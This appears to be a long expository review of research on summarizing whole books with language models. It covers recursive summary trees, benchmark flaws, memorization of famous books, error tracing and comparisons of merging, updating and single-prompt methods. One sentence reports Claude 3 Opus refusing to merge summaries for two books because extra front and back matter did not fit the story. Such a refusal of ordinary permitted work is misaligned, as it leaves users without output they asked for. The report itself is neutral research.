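The score depends on the question-answering model, UnifiedQA, as well as the summaries. Smaller versions of UnifiedQA did substantially worse on the same summaries, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the model was a primary bottleneck. The summaries may therefore have contained more than a fifth of the answers, even though the score was only 21.03.

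### Putting the question into every step

Wu and colleagues tried giving the model the reader's question in advance, which someone writing an ordinary summary wouldn't have. At each task in the tree, they asked the model to answer the question from the passage, or to summarize anything relevant if it found no answer. They had not trained the model to do this.

The researchers checked 100 final outputs themselves. When the model was given the question at every step, 29 of the 100 questions were clearly answerable from the output, and another 8 were partly answerable or could be worked out. With ordinary summary trees, built without the question, 10 were clearly answerable and 12 were partly answerable or could be worked out. Counting partial answers makes the gain smaller, 37 against 22, but still considerable for a model trained only to summarize.

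The likely reason is that the question changes which details the summaries keep. Suppose someone asks who paid for the heroine's education. A general summary of chapter 3 may well drop the benefactor's name, and no later step can restore it. If the model has the question while it summarizes the chapter, it is more likely to keep the name.

Answering questions this way takes a lot of computation, because the model has to redo the whole tree for each question. For an average training book, 30 questions would take about 6,600 summaries instead of 220. The outputs also tended to include unnecessary summary along with the answer.

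### Errors in the test itself

While checking these answers, Wu and colleagues noticed that a substantial share of the NarrativeQA questions did not seem to match their supplied text. The dataset's creators had paired Wikipedia summaries with full texts by title, and different works can share a title.

Other researchers later found similar problems. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for long inputs, corrected some NarrativeQA items, including questions whose main character never appears in the text. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) corrected the dataset more systematically in *LiteraryQA*. They kept only literary works, removed extraneous text from the documents, and used people and language models to find and fix bad questions and answers.

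Bonomo and colleagues also checked the scoring and found that every measure based on overlapping words agreed poorly with people about which systems were better. Language models used as judges, even small ones, could agree strongly with people. A correct answer can share almost no words with the reference. One NarrativeQA item in *L-Eval* asks why Mary paid off a debt for Ann's family, and the expected answer is that Mary was in love with Ann. A system that answered "she adored her" would be right but score zero on word overlap.

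Bad questions can also reward the wrong behavior. *LitSeg* (2026) describes a literary question that shortens "break out" to "break," which changes what the character did. A model that accepts the false premise may score higher than one that notices the mistake.

These findings make the exact 2021 scores hard to interpret, but researchers still use the original data. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested models on 40 of the data's shorter documents and scored the answers with ROUGE-L.

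### Good answers without the book

A mismatched text hurts a system that relies on it, but not one that already has the answer from training. Wu and colleagues found how much knowledge from training could matter when they replaced UnifiedQA with GPT-3 and gave it a few example questions and answers, but no summary or book. The 175B model matched or beat the best published results on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it was extremely close.

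They do not give the scores or name the systems in this comparison, so it is unclear whether GPT-3 also matched the system that OpenAI had first overlooked. The result is still a serious problem for the benchmark. Each story is well known enough to have a Wikipedia summary, and the questions come from those summaries, so a model trained on much of the web could learn the answers without using the story.

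The main NarrativeQA result is less affected by prior knowledge of the books, because UnifiedQA answered the questions. The researchers also ran UnifiedQA with an empty summary to measure how well it did without information about the story, and it did better with real summaries. But the summarizer was a version of GPT-3, so the summaries could have included facts from its training data.

Some summaries contain direct evidence that the model used knowledge from outside the text. Labelers reported one that mentioned Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage did not say. In another case, the model gave a fictional actor the name of a real one. A labeler also noticed that the model had added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to its summary of the prequel, *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, in which they do not appear. The prequel was one of the 40 books in the human evaluation.

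To test this, the researchers changed many of the characters' names in a *Harry Potter* book, including Voldemort's, and had the model summarize the altered text. Where the text said "you-know-who," the model wrote "Voldemort," a name that could only have come from training.

Knowledge from pretraining is often useful. The same model correctly summarized a sentence partly in Spanish, which it could do only because it had learned some Spanish. But when the model already knows the story, a correct statement in the summary is no longer evidence that the method got it from the text.

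This problem also affects BookSum, whose books are all in the public domain. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had trained on some of the same material. After looking through the summary trees, they believed that the summaries mostly followed the books' structure rather than memory. That is reasonable evidence, but this kind of inspection would miss a remembered fact that fits the passage well.

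### New books and altered books

The simplest remedy is to test on books newer than the model's training data, so the ratings of the 40 books from 2020 are better evidence than either benchmark. But a new book can still belong to a series the model knows, as the *Hunger Games* case shows. Reviews and summaries of those 40 books are also now available as training data, so the same books would provide weaker evidence about later models.

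Researchers can test whether a model is relying on memory by altering a famous book, which avoids the wait for new ones. If they change a character's name and the summary uses the original, they know the name came from memory. This test misses some cases, because a model could recall the plot of *Harry Potter* and retell it with the new names. Changing events would be a stronger test. If someone rewrote the ending so that a different character survived, a summary with the original ending would reveal the model's reliance on memory. This takes more work, because the earlier chapters have to remain consistent with the new ending.

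### Reading compared with remembering in 2026

Newer models can take in a whole novel at once, so researchers can test how much the text adds to what a model learned about the book in training. Fu, Conde and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, published in March 2026. They chose 25 classics, ranging in length from *A Doll's House* (under 30,000 words) to *The Count of Monte Cristo* (nearly half a million).

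Each model wrote five detailed plot summaries from memory, given only the title and author. It wrote five more from the full text, without the title or author and with an instruction not to use prior knowledge. The researchers then paired every memory summary with every full-text summary of the same book, making 25 pairs. A model judged which summary in each pair was more complete, scoring the pair 1 if it was the memory summary, −1 if it was the full-text summary, and 0 for a tie. A book's total could range from −25 to 25. Both models judged their own summaries and each other's.

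The average across all books favored the full text for every combination of writer and judge, and many individual books scored below −20. Making the models' word choices more random had little effect. There were four notable exceptions:

| Book | Result |
|---|---|
| *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* | Memory won clearly for Gemini (19 to 25), but not for GPT-4.1 (−3 to −25) |
| *Ulysses* | Memory won in most cases, with large variations |
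| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | Memory scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge |

Fu and colleagues suggest that very long books, poetry, plays and complicated plots are harder to summarize from the text. Length may well explain *The Count of Monte Cristo*, because models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long input, but it is less likely to explain *Hamlet*, which is short. The researchers read some of the summaries and found that Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete. Gemini tended to go chapter by chapter, and the poem has a hundred cantos. GPT-4.1 did better with the text of both works, so the problem seems to lie at least partly with Gemini rather than with the books.

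The judging limits what these results can show. The judges were asked which summary was more complete but did not have the book, so a summary could win by including invented events. The memory summary always came first in the prompt, so any preference for the first or second text would push all the scores the same way. GPT-4.1 was consistently more favorable to memory summaries than Gemini was. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of this field, model judges agree well with people when ranking whole systems but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. The overall advantage of the full text is therefore more reliable than the result for any one book, although the researchers' own reading of the four exceptions generally agreed with the judges.

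The full-text summaries may also draw on memory. A model can recognize *Pride and Prejudice* without its title, and nobody can check whether it followed the instruction to ignore prior knowledge. The experiment therefore compares memory alone with memory and the text together. Repeating it with altered versions of the same 25 books would better show how much of the summaries came from the text.

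## How the summaries go wrong and how to trace an error

The model writes about 220 summaries for an average book, and a low rating for the final one does not show which summary caused the problem. But labelers described what was wrong in some detail, and the saved tree of summaries makes it possible to look for the cause.

### What labelers reported

Wu and colleagues list the problems roughly in order of frequency and severity, but they give no counts:

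1. The model mixed up characters. It attributed actions to the wrong people and often got their relationships wrong. Sometimes it gave the protagonist the name of a minor character, or even the author's name.
2. It missed the main point and included disjointed, unimportant details instead. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In fantasy and science fiction, the model failed to work in key facts about the invented world.
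3. It stuck to specific events. It rarely described a character's state of mind or the author's intent, or reduced a long chain of events to a single one.
4. It focused too much on earlier material.
5. It handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly. Examples include *The Midnight Library*, which involves several universes, and *Transcendent Kingdom*, which is not in chronological order.
6. Occasionally it chose a quotation that misrepresented a character, such as one who was hiding their identity by acting like someone else.

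These failures did not happen every time. The best RL summary of *A Promised Land* opens with Obama winning the presidency, so whether a summary included that book's main point was partly due to chance.

### Where the mistakes come from

Wu and colleagues suggest causes for some of these problems. In general, the model can misread a passage, or the passage can lack the context needed to understand it. The model can also drop a detail before its importance is clear, or confuse who did what when combining summaries. Most of the listed failures could have more than one of these causes.

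The simplest kind of error is misreading the text. Wu and colleagues say that long dialogues and misinterpreted pronouns made the model's confusion between characters worse. In a long conversation where the book's author rarely names the speaker, the model can attribute a line to the wrong character even though the passage contains enough information to identify the right one. A stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes.

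They also think that joining summaries probably adds to the confusion, and their printed samples contain likely examples. The imitation model's summary of *Big Summer* begins with a woman called Christina, who has a baby and moves to a cottage. Christina then gets a job with Leela and goes to a party with Drue. In the human summary, Daphne, the heroine, works with Leela and knows Drue. The model has combined the two women, and Daphne's name never appears. If a later passage referred to its heroine only as "I" or "she", the model may have taken the name Christina from its earlier summaries.

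The RL summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* has the opposite problem. The human summary mentions one brother, Nana, who dies of an overdose. In the model's summary, a brother called Buzz dies of a heroin overdose, and in the next paragraph Nana also dies of a heroin overdose. A reader would think two young men had died. The novel's jumps in time may have contributed, because they can put two accounts of the same death far apart in the text.

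The focus on earlier material is harder to explain. Length limits can't be the main reason, because the models rarely reached them. They presumably did cut off two of the imitation model's printed summaries, for *Big Summer* and *The Vanishing Half*, which break off mid-sentence, and a summary that lists events in order loses the ending when it runs out of space. Much of the training used only the opening pages of books, which may also have had an effect.

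### A dance that becomes a proposal

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* of an error caused by missing context. In one passage, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the passage alone does not. The model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage."

The table shows how this mistake could reach the final summary. The leaf summary paraphrases the real mistake, but the higher-level summaries are invented examples.

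| Step | Input | Summary | Does the input support it? | Is it true of the novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | A passage in which a man asks for Elizabeth's hand | He asks for her hand in marriage | It seems to | No |
| Height 1 | About a dozen leaf summaries | Elizabeth receives an early proposal | Yes | No |
| Height 2 | Up to eight height-1 summaries | After an early proposal, Elizabeth receives two more | Yes | No |
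| Final summary | Two or three height-2 summaries | Elizabeth receives four proposals and accepts the last | Yes | No, there are three |

All three summaries above the leaf are faithful to their inputs, so labelers should have rated them as accurate. To catch the mistake at the leaf, a labeler would have had to use the same short passage and earlier summaries to work out that the man wanted to dance.

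The mistake is also believable. Elizabeth receives proposals later in the novel, so one more would not look strange to someone reading only the summaries.

Errors can spread to later summaries at the same level as well as to higher-level ones, because the leaf summary becomes part of the previous context for the passages that follow. If the same man is cold to Elizabeth a few pages later, the model may make a second error because of the first and describe him as a rejected suitor.

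Wu and colleagues say the *Pride and Prejudice* mistake illustrates a general weakness in their setup. The model has to write each summary from local context, without having read the rest of the book.

### Clues and themes that disappear

The same setup makes it hard to choose which details to keep. For example, the model summarizes the first chapter of a mystery without access to the last chapter, which would show which details matter.

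The RL summary of *Big Summer* that labelers scored 5 leaves out a connection needed to understand the ending. It opens with Daphne getting a job as the face of Leef Fashion. In the last paragraph, she suspects a woman who has changed her name to Leela Thakoon. The summary omits that Leela owns the clothing line from the first paragraph, so a reader would miss that the killer is Daphne's new employer. The human summarizer knew the ending and named Leela in the first sentence. The model had to summarize the opening before it reached the solution, and the opening alone probably gave little sign that the clothing designer's name mattered.

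An average book goes through four summarizing steps. The table illustrates how quickly details disappear if a detail has the same chance of surviving each step. All the chances are invented.

| Chance of surviving each step | After one step | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
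| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A major event, such as the main character's death, might belong in the top row. A clue might belong in the third row until the solution reveals its importance. If the clue is in the first chapter and the solution is in the last, the two normally don't appear together until the final task. By then the clue has been through three steps and has only a 12.5 percent chance of having survived. If it has been lost, the final step can't restore it, even if the model does that step well. If its importance had been clear from the start, the clue might have had the 81 percent chance shown in the top row.

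A theme spread thinly over many chapters, such as growing resentment, is even harder to preserve. Suppose a novel has 30 small signs that a woman resents her sister, and each has a 20 percent chance of surviving each summarization step. On average, six would remain in the leaf summaries and about one in the height-1 summaries. The model first gets an overview of a large part of the book at height 2, when too few signs are left to form a pattern.

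These figures may be too pessimistic. Once a leaf summary mentions the resentment, the model has it as context for the next passages and may be more likely to include further signs. A good height-1 summary could also replace three small incidents with "she grows bitter toward her sister", which is much more likely to survive than any of the incidents. But this works only if enough signs are close together.

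Clues would also be easier for the model to recover than themes. If it could query earlier chapters, it could look up who Leela was as soon as her name came up in the solution. It would be less likely to look up the sisters, because nothing in the later summaries would prompt a query about them.

### Following a claim down the tree

Someone who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it as follows:

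1. Write the claim as a single statement that the text can confirm or contradict. "Elizabeth receives four proposals" is really four claims, so check each proposal separately.
2. Look for the claim in the summaries that the model joined to write the final one. If they don't support it, the final step introduced the error.
3. If one of them does support it, check that summary against its own input. Include the previous context, since a wrong name may have come from there. Repeat this until you reach a leaf summary.
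4. Compare the leaf summary with its passage. If the passage does not support the claim, the model either misread it or took the claim from an earlier summary.
5. If the passage does seem to support the claim, read the surrounding pages.

The error began at the lowest summary that contains it, which for the false proposal is the leaf summary. Step 5 matters here because the passage does mention Elizabeth's hand, and someone who stopped at step 4 might conclude that the model was right.

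Tracing a claim takes much less reading than checking the whole book. Based on Dynamically Typed's word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, tracing one claim requires reading fewer than 1,900 words on average, or about 7 percent of the play, plus any previous context and surrounding pages.

### Where later models made their errors

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) automates this kind of tracing. It gives a language model one claim and the summaries directly below it. The model picks out sentences that support or contradict the claim and decides whether they support all of it. VeriTrail then moves down to the texts behind those sentences and repeats the check. If a claim turns out to be false, VeriTrail attributes the error to the last summary that supported it.

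The program, which goes through the summaries step by step, was tested on summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two models from 2023 or earlier, had written of 22 books. People had judged 14 percent of the 734 claims in the final summaries to be not fully supported by the books. The most thorough version of the program caught 71 percent of these, and about three quarters of its flags were correct. When given the whole book without the tree of summaries, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31 percent and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18 percent.

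The researchers also looked at where errors began, using claims from six of the books. The program attributed 20 percent of the errors it caught to summaries of the book's own text, 47 percent to the first merge and 32 percent to the final summary. Merging therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of these errors, even though an average book had fewer than four merging tasks and dozens of passages to summarize.

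This supports the suspicion that joining summaries causes confusion, but the exact shares are uncertain because each version of the program caught only about 24 false claims on average, and a language model decided where each one began. The count also includes only errors that reached the final summary. If the model misread a minor scene and a later step dropped it, that mistake wasn't counted, so misreading is probably more common than the 20 percent figure suggests.

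The 2021 model may also have had a different mix of errors. Its passages were less than a third as long, so it was more likely to lack context at the leaves. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify invented content, so they add source text back when merging.

### What tracing misses

Tracing starts with a claim in the summary, so it cannot find omissions. One summary of *A Promised Land* left out Obama's presidency. A reader could trace every sentence in it, find each one accurate, and still not learn that the most important fact was missing.

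A person who knows which fact is missing can trace it in the other direction by finding the relevant passage, checking its leaf summary, and moving up until the fact disappears. But knowing that a fact is missing usually requires knowing the book. Someone who doesn't know it could instead read all the leaf summaries, which for *Romeo and Juliet* are less than a quarter as long as the play. This would reveal what the model dropped while merging, but not what it had already left out of the leaf summaries.

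Tracing is also difficult when a claim draws on many parts of the book. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a true claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the connected stories of three women. The evidence is subtle and scattered through the book. Their program found the three women but not enough evidence of a connection, so it wrongly marked the claim as unsupported. A general statement about resentment between sisters would be hard to check for the same reason.

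If the model remembered a claim from training, the claim may be true even though tracing finds no source for it.

An automated checker can make the same kind of mistake as the summarizer. One summary in Metropolitansky and Larson's data described a woman called Charlie as eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". The checker found evidence that she was eager to see Harry, inferred from this that they were married, and accepted the claim.

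## Choosing between a tree, a running summary and the whole book at once

Wu and colleagues had to cut books up to fit their models' context window, but many current models can take in a whole novel. The 150 novels that Hicke and colleagues studied in 2026 averaged about 147,000 tokens, and all nine of their models had context windows of more than 500,000. Very long books can still exceed a model's context window. *The Count of Monte Cristo* takes close to 600,000 tokens, and according to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, very few models could hold that much in March 2026.

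Splitting an ordinary novel into pieces is now optional, because some models can take in the whole book at once. This helps because a model that works on pieces can miss the connections between them, but a model given the whole book may still make poor use of some of it.

### How each method reads a book

Hierarchical merging uses the same tree structure as the 2021 method, usually without the training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used an existing model with three prompts: one for summarizing a chunk, one for merging several summaries, and one for merging summaries with earlier merged summaries as context.

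*Incremental updating* keeps one running summary. The model summarizes the first chunk, then revises that summary using the second chunk, and so on to the end of the book. Whenever the summary gets too long, the model shortens it in response to a separate prompt.

The third method is to put the whole book into one prompt and ask for a summary.

Suppose a novel mentions an anonymous letter in chapter 2 and reveals in chapter 30 who wrote it. In a tree, the model summarizes chapter 30 without seeing chapter 2, so it can connect the two only in a late merge, if both details are still in the summaries. With a running summary, the model can connect them as soon as it reaches chapter 30, but only if the summary still mentions the letter. With the whole book in one prompt, the model has both details but may overlook the letter among 147,000 other tokens.

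A running summary puts details through far more rewriting than a tree does. The books in Chang and colleagues' test averaged 190,000 tokens, which makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens and 92 updates, any of which could remove a detail. In an average tree from 2021, a detail had to survive only four summarizing steps. The simpler version of the tree is also quicker to run, because its chunk summaries don't depend on one another and a program can request them all at once. Each update to a running summary has to wait for the previous one.

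Sometimes a better instruction for each chunk prevents the loss. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long text. The model should return the two smallest numbers from each chunk, because returning only the second-smallest would miss the answer if the text's two smallest numbers were in different chunks. Such an instruction is much harder to write for a novel, because nobody knows in advance which details, such as a letter, will matter.

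### Coherence and detail

Chang and colleagues expected merging to cause more confusion than updating, especially in novels that jump around in time, because in merging the model summarizes later chunks without any information about what came before. To test this, they bought 100 books published within the previous year and had GPT-4 summarize each one both ways.

Four annotators with long proofreading experience read the summaries but not the books. They highlighted each passage that confused them and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 problems in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When annotators checked one another's marks for some of the books, they agreed with about 80 percent of them.

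Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types. The table gives the number of each type per 100 sentences.

| Type of problem | What confuses the reader | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
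| Discontinuity | The story jumps suddenly in time or viewpoint | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is wrong or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In an entity omission, a summary might mention a "mysterious man" and never identify him. One inconsistent summary seemed to say that the hero conducted a wedding between his brother and their mother.

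In total, updating produced about 22 problems per 100 sentences and merging about 13. This difference is smaller than the raw counts suggest, because the updated summaries were longer. Merging still did better on everything except contradictions, where the two were practically equal. Chang and colleagues think this is because updating is harder. At each step the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary, whereas in a tree it only summarizes or merges.

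Chang and colleagues then automated the annotators' work. GPT-4 receives the whole summary, definitions of the eight problems and worked examples, and checks one sentence at a time. The score is the percentage of sentences in which it finds no problem. Annotators agreed with 78 percent of GPT-4's marks, nearly the same as for human marks, so the researchers used this score to compare more models.

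| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Score with merging | Score with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 2,048 | 72.4 | Could not do the task |

The two rows for Claude 2 are the most useful for choosing a method now. With 88,000-token chunks, an average book needs two updates instead of 92, and the disadvantage of updating disappears. Merging did not benefit from larger chunks, so the poor results for updating seem to come mainly from repeated rewriting, which a model with a large context window can mostly avoid.

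A summary can score highly without being good, because neither the annotators nor GPT-4 had the book. It can also avoid unexplained characters by mentioning few characters at all, and both OpenAI models tended to write vague sentences about themes such as resilience. When the same annotators compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the updated summary for its level of detail 83 percent of the time and the merged one 11 percent. They preferred the merged summary for structure, by 59 percent to 35, but overall by only 54 to 44. Some of them would accept a little confusion to get more of the story.

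*BookAsSumQA*, a later comparison, also slightly favors merging. It tested summaries of 30 public-domain books by having a model answer questions from the summaries, each of which focused on one aspect of a book, such as romance or mystery. With GPT-4o-mini, merging scored 22.5 on ROUGE-1 and updating scored 21.9. On the longest books, a system that searched the text for relevant passages did about as well as merging. It has to index a book only once, which saves work for someone who wants many different summaries of the same book.

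Updating a running summary can also skew its emphasis. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that a model doing this tended either to keep what it already had or to focus on the newest document. The tests used scientific papers and other collections of documents, so the effect on novels could differ.

### Accuracy according to people who had read the books

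In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying people to read whole books by hiring people who had already read them for pleasure. Fourteen readers listed 26 works of fiction published in 2023 or 2024, too recent to appear much in the models' training data. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 separate claims.

The readers labeled each claim, explained their decision and quoted evidence from the book where they could. This took about 11 hours per book, and each reader earned $200 for it. Even excluding the cost of reading, checking one summary cost $40, compared with $15 for a coherence check in the earlier study.

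| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 84.6% |
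| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 65.4% |

The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus usually had the whole book in a single chunk and had no summaries to merge. It did best, but the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the size of the chunks. GPT-4 Turbo also worked with very large chunks, and it was no more faithful than GPT-4 with chunks of 2,048 tokens. The study can't separate the two effects, though, because it tested each model at only one chunk size.

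Larger chunks may have helped the models get the order of events right. Readers complained about chronology in 33 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 36 percent of those by GPT-4 Turbo, which both used larger chunks, compared with 46 to 62 percent for the three models that used small chunks.

Most false claims were about what happened or about the state of a character or relationship. One summary said that a young man's father was pressuring him to join the family business, but according to the reader, the father was bribing people so that his son could have the job he wanted. Refuting half of the false claims took this kind of indirect reasoning, because no single sentence in the book contradicted them.

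Between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries left out key events, so a summary in which 90 percent of the claims are faithful may still be a poor guide to the plot.

The readers also noticed that several models confused characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedication, because Kim and colleagues had left in each book's front and back matter. Claude 3 Opus did not make this mistake, but for two books it refused to merge the summaries because the extra material did not fit the story. Removing back matter is easy, and although it had not seemed necessary in 2021, it seems worth doing with these newer models.

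Accuracy remained a problem in 2025. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* gives faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 for sentences in book summaries, well below the usual scores on short texts. Sentences unrelated to the book's key facts were especially likely to be invented, so readers have the most reason to doubt side details.

### Giving the merging step some of the book back

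To give the model a chance to correct earlier mistakes, Ou and Lapata carried some of the book's own text up the tree:

1. A program cuts the book into chunks of 8,000 tokens, and the model summarizes each one.
2. For each chunk, the program also selects original text of about the same length as the summary.
3. The program joins the summaries of neighboring chunks, and separately joins the selected text.
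4. The model writes a higher-level summary from this material.
5. The program selects the most relevant parts of the joined text to go with the new summary, and the process repeats up to the top.

The researchers tried three ways of selecting the text. One used a separate model trained to pick out important sentences. Another searched the chunk for passages similar to the chunk's summary. In the third, the summarizing model cited passages as it wrote, and the program kept the ones the model cited most.

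The more important choice, in step 4, is whether the model receives the summaries along with the original text (*support*) or only the original text (*replace*). Suppose a chunk summary says that the heroine's brother has died, but a selected passage describes him as ill. With support, the model can compare the two and may correct the error. Replacement removes the false statement, along with everything else in the summary that the selected passages don't cover.

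Ou and Lapata tested these methods on 194 books published after 2022, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. As a simple baseline, they also gave the model the book in one prompt. The table gives the results for important sentences picked by the separate model. "Match" is PRISMA, which breaks the new summary and an expert's summary into single facts and scores how well they agree. "Support" is AlignScore, which estimates how well the book's text supports the summary.

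| Method | Match, 8B model | Match, 70B model | Support, 8B model | Support, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with the book cut to fit | 33.2 | 35.2 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary merging | 37.8 | 42.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Merging with original text as support | 39.2 | 45.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| Merging with original text as replacement | 22.3 | 23.5 | 61.1 | 59.7 |

Adding the text as support improved on ordinary merging for both models and both measures, though only slightly for the smaller model. Supporting the summaries with cited passages gave a worse match than ordinary merging did.

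Replacing the summaries with original text scores well on one measure and very badly on the other. Summaries written from original text stay close to the book's wording, which helps their support score. But original text takes a lot of space to describe one event, so fewer events fit into the merging step. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. Giving the merging step four times as much room helped, but the results were still far worse than the support version's.

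They also checked the 70B model's summaries of one novel by hand. With support, 73 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59 percent for ordinary merging, 60 percent for one prompt and 49 percent for replacement. This agrees with the match scores and suggests that the support scores are misleading here, but it is very little evidence. If each summary made 22 claims, which would fit the percentages, the support version got only three more right than ordinary merging.

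### One prompt against a tree

The first two rows of the table compare a tree with a single prompt on the same books and models. The tree's summaries matched the experts' summaries better, by 4.6 points with the smaller model and 7.0 with the larger one. The text supported the single prompt's summaries better with the smaller model, and both methods' summaries equally well with the larger one. The hand check of one novel found almost no difference.

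The comparison was somewhat unfair to the single prompt. Llama 3.1 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and the books averaged about 133,000, so many of them had to be cut to fit. The model could not summarize the missing text from a single prompt, but the expert could, and the tree covered the whole of each book.

The result also comes from fairly weak models near their input limits, where splitting should help most. In the tests in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, most models became much less accurate at looking up stored values once the input passed tens of thousands of tokens. A 2026 model with a context window several times larger may not have this problem with an ordinary novel. The Llama results are a good reason to use a tree when a book barely fits in the context window, but they are weak evidence about books that fit easily.

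### Beginnings and endings

The 2021 model gave too much weight to earlier material, but models that read large parts of a book at once tend to give too much to later material. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2 left out the whole first generation of a family in the novel *A History of Burning* and concentrated on the end. Kim and colleagues' readers said that the ending was overemphasized in 7.7 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and at least 20 percent of Claude 3 Opus's.

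To measure this, Hicke and colleagues gave a novel's first chapter a position near 0 and its last a position near 1, then averaged the positions of the chapters that each summary described. Human summaries averaged 0.54, slightly past the middle, while those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.57.

That difference is only about one chapter in a novel of average length, but an average doesn't show how coverage is distributed. Coverage in GPT-5.4's summaries spiked distinctly in the last part of the book, while human summaries covered the novel fairly evenly. Two of the nine models, GLM 4 and Llama 4 Scout, did not emphasize the end more than people did.

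The best evidence that long inputs contribute to this comes from giving the same models only the title and author. Their summaries then averaged 0.53, compared with 0.56 or 0.57 with the full text. The full text was still a clear advantage overall, since the models skipped 27 percent of chapters with it and 42 percent without it.

Hicke and colleagues also looked inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9B), to see which chapters it drew on most as it wrote each sentence. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, about 90 percent of the sentences described the chapter the model was drawing on most. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figure was only about 30 percent. The model seems to have had more trouble finding the right part of a longer book, though four novels and one small model are limited evidence.

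Hicke and colleagues did not test whether a tree built with GPT-5.4 would cover a novel more evenly. The 2021 model's summaries favored beginnings, but it had trained heavily on opening pages, so the same bias might not appear in a tree built with a newer model.

### Asking a model to check the summary

Someone using any of these methods may want another model to check the summary for mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried this on 723 claims about seven of their books. Readers had judged 69 of the claims to be false. Their best judge was Claude 3 Opus, which received the whole book and one claim at a time.

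They scored the judges with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most claims of a given kind and seldom mislabels other claims as that kind. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.955 on true claims, but so few claims were false that a judge that accepted every claim would have scored 0.95. The score on false claims is therefore the one that matters, and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.582, too low for it to be a reliable judge. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.386 on false claims when given the whole book, and 0.249 when given five relevant passages found by a search program.

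*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests newer models on a related task. It uses 29 Chinese novels and runs of chapters from English books, with lengths from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model receives the text and a summary, and has to decide whether the summary contains false information. Half of the 600 test summaries do. Each score in the table is the average of two percentages, the share of accurate summaries the model judged correctly and the share of false ones, so guessing would score 50.

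| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B), trained for this task | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

The paper concludes that accuracy falls as texts get longer. This is true of several models, but not of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best single model at 100,000 tokens. A small model did nearly as well as the leading ones after training on about 5,000 examples, so length was not an absolute barrier. Each of the two longest lengths had only 100 test summaries, so small differences between models there are unreliable.

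When DeepSeek V3 compared short pieces of the summary with matching pieces of the novel, its accuracy was lower than when it had the full text, and fell to about the level of guessing. The method counted a summary as accurate only if every piece passed, so one mistaken rejection was enough to reject an accurate summary. GPT-5.2, which made fewer mistakes on each piece, did slightly better this way than with the full text.

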